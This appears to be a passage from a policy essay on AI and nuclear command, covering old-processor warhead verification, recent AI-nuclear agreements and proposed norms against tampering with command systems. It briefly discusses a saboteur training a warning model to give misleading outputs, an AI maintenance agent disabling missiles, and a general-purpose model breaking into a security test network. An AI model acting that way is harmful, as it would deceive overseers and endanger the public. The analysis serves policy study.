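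Both sides have to trust the computer used to verify a warhead. The warhead's owner fears that the device secretly stores the measurements, while the inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that makes it pass a dummy as real. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for either side to check one by one, and whichever country supplies it, the other will be suspicious.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using old processors to inspect warheads. Their prototype compares the gamma rays from an object with those from a reference object and reports whether they match. It runs on the 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and was later used in the Apple II. The chip's designers could hardly have foreseen its use in warhead inspections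 decades later, so they are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for that purpose. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an optical microscope, so each side can compare it with others bought second-hand.

The old chip makes the trusted computing base much smaller. A program for it can be short enough for experts from both countries to read every instruction, so they would not have to trust a compiler that might be compromised like Thompson's. The detector, the memory and the power supply still need checking, and somebody could make a modern counterfeit of an old chip.

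Random selection can catch some of the remaining tampering. Suppose the host country supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine home to pull apart, before any of them has been near a warhead. If the host has tampered with one device, the inspectors have a 90% chance of taking it home. If it has tampered with all ten, every device they take home will have been altered, though they still have to recognise the alteration.

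The prototype shows that rivals may be able to agree on a measurement without trusting each other, as long as both can examine the device that makes it. A treaty that relied on such a device would not require relations to improve first, and might help improve them by letting each side watch the other give up warheads. But Kütt and Glaser built their device in a laboratory, and no pair of nuclear rivals has yet used it when dismantling a weapon.

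The method also cannot make AI trustworthy. An old processor such as the 6502 can compare two short lists of radiation counts, but it could not run a modern language model or sort thousands of satellite images. In supporting systems, the method therefore applies to jobs simple enough to do without AI. Two rivals could, for example, use old processors in a device that confirms a warning message is genuine before passing it between their capitals, and keep any learned model outside that device.

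## Agreements and proposals on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024

Rivals could use such a device only under an agreement, and few agreements between them remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and barred each from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Its expiry ended one of the few binding promises to leave a rival's satellites alone. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed without agreeing on a final document. The conference also failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

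Governments have still made some promises that bear on AI, but most of them barely reach supporting systems.

| Commitment | What it covers | Reach into supporting systems |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Britain and France, long-standing policy | Actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out | Warning and intelligence, but probably not maintenance or suppliers |
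| US law, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including the working of weapons and the checking of orders | Some, on a generous reading |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | Command networks, but not clearly their suppliers |
| China, Russia and the United States, November 2026 | A future dialogue on nuclear risks | Undecided |

### Human control, and over what

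On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement does not cover the steps leading up to that decision, so it does not conflict with US Strategic Command's stated use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander as saying in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", because they help staff interpret vast streams of data.

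The British and French policy goes further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This covers missile warnings, because they inform the decision, but almost certainly not a spare-parts database. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who clicks "confirm" on a model's assessment is involved.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It mentions three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the loss of the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The first could apply to an AI maintenance agent that left missiles unable to fire, if "safeguards" includes the "always" half of the always/never requirement.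 But the word could equally refer only to preventing unauthorised use. The section is a statement of policy, and it provides no test for whether AI has compromised a safeguard and no penalty if it has.

The Arms Control Association says the principle of keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. This criticism applies to all three texts.

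### The resolution that no nuclear state supported

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, and not just of the launch decision. It urges nuclear states to publish policies committing to this and to tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

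Its preamble comes closer to Avin and Amadae's concern than any other intergovernmental text in the table. It mentions malfunction, intrusion and misleading outputs as possible causes of accidental or unauthorised use. But it still proposes human control and oversight as the remedy, which would not reveal a backdoor. An officer with full authority over a warning model could still believe the outputs a saboteur had trained it to produce.

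The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, Russia, North Korea, Israel and France) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so none of the nine voted in favour.

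*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons these states gave for their positions on the resolution. Russia said that the nuclear states should first discuss the matter among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems and missed other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. That complaint could also apply to risks involving suppliers and warhead simulations.

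The resolution takes note of earlier American, British and French promises to maintain human control, but the three governments would not support a text that applied such control to whole command systems without also praising AI. The United States was also becoming more hostile to UN work on military AI in general. It supported a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology.

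Mennesson and Harjani still think the resolution is useful because it gives states a place to develop shared expectations and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* is less positive, and says that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve. Russia's objection at least suggests a way forward, since the nuclear states have their own forum.

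### New York and Shenzhen

The "P5 process" is a series of informal meetings among officials from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. A month later, none of the five governments had described what they discussed. In April, France, the current chair, had proposed discussing strategic risks, the production of nuclear material, the test-ban treaty and a future security framework. AI would fit under strategic risks or the security framework, but it was not listed separately.

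American officials were also talking to China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test in 2020. In *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported for CNN that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. They also reported that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association three days later. Such visits could help settle a dispute about explosions, but they would reveal very little about the software on a laboratory's computers.

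On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first trilateral summit. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Trump called the summit one of the most momentous in many years, as reported in Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). President Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

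The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had listed what a productive meeting might deliver, including a promise by all three countries to keep meaningful human control over nuclear use, senior-level channels for discussing AI, and fail-safe reviews by each country of its own forces. It advised modest expectations but said that a commitment to dialogue, with clear instructions to begin, would be significant. The leaders made that commitment but set no date, so their instructions were arguably unclear.

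### Promises to leave command systems alone

Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision does not stop a rival from tampering with the systems that inform it. Avin and Amadae therefore propose three international norms: states should not attack each other's nuclear command, intelligence and surveillance systems or their personnel; they should not weaponise machine learning, especially for cyber and influence operations; and they should share good security practice.

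The first has precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1989 they agreed that their forces, when operating near each other in peacetime, would not interfere with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. China was not a party to either agreement. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the major powers also promise not to hack one another's nuclear command systems.

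Parties to a pledge like Danzig's have to specify which systems it covers. Avin and Amadae's version covers the satellites, intelligence networks and logistics that nuclear forces share with conventional ones, so it would be almost impossible to fight a conventional war while obeying it. A narrower version might protect only missile-warning sensors and the links that carry launch orders. But the parties would still have to tell each other which networks those were, which would also reveal good targets.

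Such a pledge would also have to address espionage. Espionage looks so much like preparation for sabotage that a pledge allowing it would leave most of the doubt in place. A pledge forbidding it would require intelligence services to stop watching what they most want to watch, and their governments would lose information that can be reassuring in a crisis.

The ban on targeting personnel could forbid too much, depending on how it is worded. In Avin and Amadae's example of an influence campaign, an attacker sends cautious people accounts of past nuclear accidents. A norm against foreign governments posing as someone else could forbid this fairly easily, but a norm against trying to change minds about nuclear weapons would also forbid ordinary diplomacy and much of what peace groups do.

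### What each side would give up

The United States might gain the most from such a pledge because its forces depend heavily on satellites. It would also have to give up left-of-launch attacks, which are attractive against a small arsenal like North Korea's. Acton's account of American war plans suggests that the military would be just as reluctant to lose the option against Russia or China, though he doubts such attacks would work.

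China and Russia could object that the pledge would protect American conventional power. In a war over Taiwan, a satellite that carries both nuclear orders and messages to the fleet would be off limits even while American aircraft carriers were using it. Both governments also have broader reasons to hold back. China says its arsenal is too small to join three-way arms-control talks, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia has made further steps to reduce nuclear risks conditional on a change in American support for Ukraine.

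Unequal arsenal size is a much weaker objection to a pledge between countries to keep out of each other's warning computers than to a limit on warheads. Countries with 600 and 5,000 warheads can both make that pledge, and the one with 600 arguably benefits more because it has more reason to fear a disarming strike.

The objection about shared satellites is stronger, but the United States could weaken it by using dedicated satellites for nuclear messages, and it has started buying them. In 2025 the US Space Force chose Boeing to build a new generation of satellites for nuclear command, and it is buying other satellites for protected battlefield communications. Once the two are separate, China and Russia would give up much less by pledging not to attack the nuclear satellites. Until those satellites are in orbit, any narrow pledge about warning systems or launch orders will also protect some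 conventional operations.

### Weapons that are also tools

Avin and Amadae's second norm would extend limits on weaponised machine learning beyond nuclear systems, because techniques pass easily from one field to another. They were right about that, but such limits would be hard to draw for the same reason, and the norm looks less workable now than when they proposed it. Neither of two cases that show the difficulty involved a separate weapon that a treaty could have banned. The attackers that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in autumn 2026 had combined cheap AI models with software for testing one's own defences. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, is a general-purpose model that programmers use to write and repair code.

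Governments could still agree on how to use these models, but a ban on using them against nuclear command systems would repeat the first norm. A broader ban on using them for any cyber operation would require governments to give up a large part of modern intelligence work, and criminals would ignore it.

### Helping a rival defend itself

The norm on sharing good practice looks the most promising because it relies on self-interest. Avin and Amadae argue that the United States could lose the most if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned, so it benefits when that system is secure. They propose that nuclear states share computer platforms whose security has been mathematically proven, as well as advice, including advice to keep machine learning out of nuclear command systems.

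This argument is strongest for faults that could show Russian officers a false attack or let somebody launch without permission. Almost any American would be safer if Russia repaired those. The argument is more disputable for faults that could stop a real Russian launch order from getting through, since an American planner might see such a fault as a way to save American cities. But a Russian government that doubted its communications might give junior officers permission to fire or rely more on automatic systems, which would be worse for everyone. It would be sensible to begin with false warnings, where the two countries' interests overlap most. For instance, American engineers could explain why they stopped using filler messages in the format of an attack warning after 1980, without revealing anything about their present network.

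The bigger obstacle is that the recipient may not trust the help. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials were wary of American technology in the warheads themselves, because it might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A country that installs donated security equipment relies on a component that could be compromised.

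Software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification is unusually good to share, because Russia could verify it without relying on American engineers' word. Russian specialists could read the specification, check the proof with their own checker and compile the code on their own machines. They could even ask a Russian AI model to look for flaws in the specification. But such proofs cover neither the hardware nor what a model has learned, so this kind of sharing suits message-handling software much better than early-warning models.

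### An opening, or cheap talk?

Perry World House argues that AI could restart nuclear cooperation. It doubts that Cold War treaties between two superpowers can serve as a model for three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. But concern about AI has produced some political momentum, and nuclear diplomacy could "piggyback" on it. The centre thinks agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than in most other areas of AI or nuclear policy. It has started a project to find measures that China, different possible US administrations and the other nuclear powers might accept.

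The best evidence for this view is the timing of the agreement between Biden and Xi. China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, when the two countries still could not discuss how many warheads each should have, China agreed to a joint statement about nuclear weapons because the subject was AI. Both countries agreed that a computer should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

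A sceptic would reply that the governments could agree because they gave up nothing. No government has publicly said it wants to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and Perry World House says this was fairly easy to disavow. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the sender. If the receiver also cannot check the message, an honest government and a dishonest one may well say the same thing.

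Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would make a certain pledge 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time. After hearing the pledge, the government should put the chance at

(0.333 × 0.95) / (0.333 × 0.95 + 0.667 × 0.90) ≈ 0.35

which is hardly a change. If the rival instead does something that a trustworthy state would do 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 86%. That would clear even the 83% bar that a state worried about hidden access to its command system faced in the earlier example from Kydd's theory. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why the number of pledges matters much less than whether a dishonest state would also make them.

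Past promises about computers partly support the sceptic. In January 1994 the American and Russian presidents promised to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither country could inspect the other's guidance computers. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The security firm FireEye counted far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups a year later, but the decline had begun before the promise, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

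Even so, a non-binding promise can be useful when both sides want the same thing and only need to know that the other does too. The 1994 promise may have done a little good, because a missile launched by accident would have been more likely to land in the ocean. A promise about human control could help officials in Beijing or Moscow who already argue against automation by giving them something to quote. That benefit is small, and it does not extend to the satellites, databases and suppliers' software that the promise leaves out.

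### Steps that would be hard to fake

Several steps would be better evidence that AI is helping rivals cooperate, because the other side could see them or a state planning to cheat would be reluctant to take them.

| Step | What a rival could observe | What it would cost a state that meant to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy naming the systems it covers | The text, and any public contracts that contradict it | Little, unless its budgets are public |
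| Give notice of missile tests | Launches that match the notices, or fail to | The chance to test without warning |
| Put nuclear messages on separate satellites | New satellites and years of spending | Billions of dollars, and the protection that shared satellites give its conventional forces |
| Report signs of interference with warning systems | The report, during or soon after the event | Secrecy about what it is able to detect |
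| Disclose a flaw in the rival's command system | A flaw that the rival's engineers can confirm | A way into the system |

An agreement to give notice of missile tests would have little to do with AI, but compliance would be easy to check because satellites detect launches. Russia already has such agreements with China and the United States, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants those two countries to negotiate one with each other. If talks on AI can lead to a rapprochement, they should eventually produce agreements like this on other subjects.

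The fail-safe reviews on the Initiative's list could make each country's forces safer, but they would do less to reassure a rival, who could not see how thorough the reviews were or whether they had happened. A government could provide more reassurance by publishing a short account of what its reviewers examined and what kinds of problem they found. The Arms Control Association also suggests technical talks about "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Outsiders could not verify these barriers either, but the talks would show how seriously each side took the problem.

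Reporting interference may be the most useful step for supporting systems, and the 1971 agreement provides a model. China could join a new version, and the parties could extend it from warning systems to the satellites and ground networks that serve them. It would require no inspections, because the victim does the reporting. However, victims cannot report intrusions they fail to detect, and they may prefer to watch a known intruder secretly. Still, if American engineers found foreign code in a satellite's control network during a crisis, their government would have an agreed way to ask Beijing about it before anyone drew conclusions.

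The dialogue promised in Shenzhen will provide an early test, since its date and list of delegates will be easy to see. Diplomats can repeat the statement about human control on their own. They would need the officers and engineers who run the supporting systems, and permission from governments for those people to speak, to discuss what happens when someone retrains a warning model or who should call whom when a relay satellite behaves unexpectedly.
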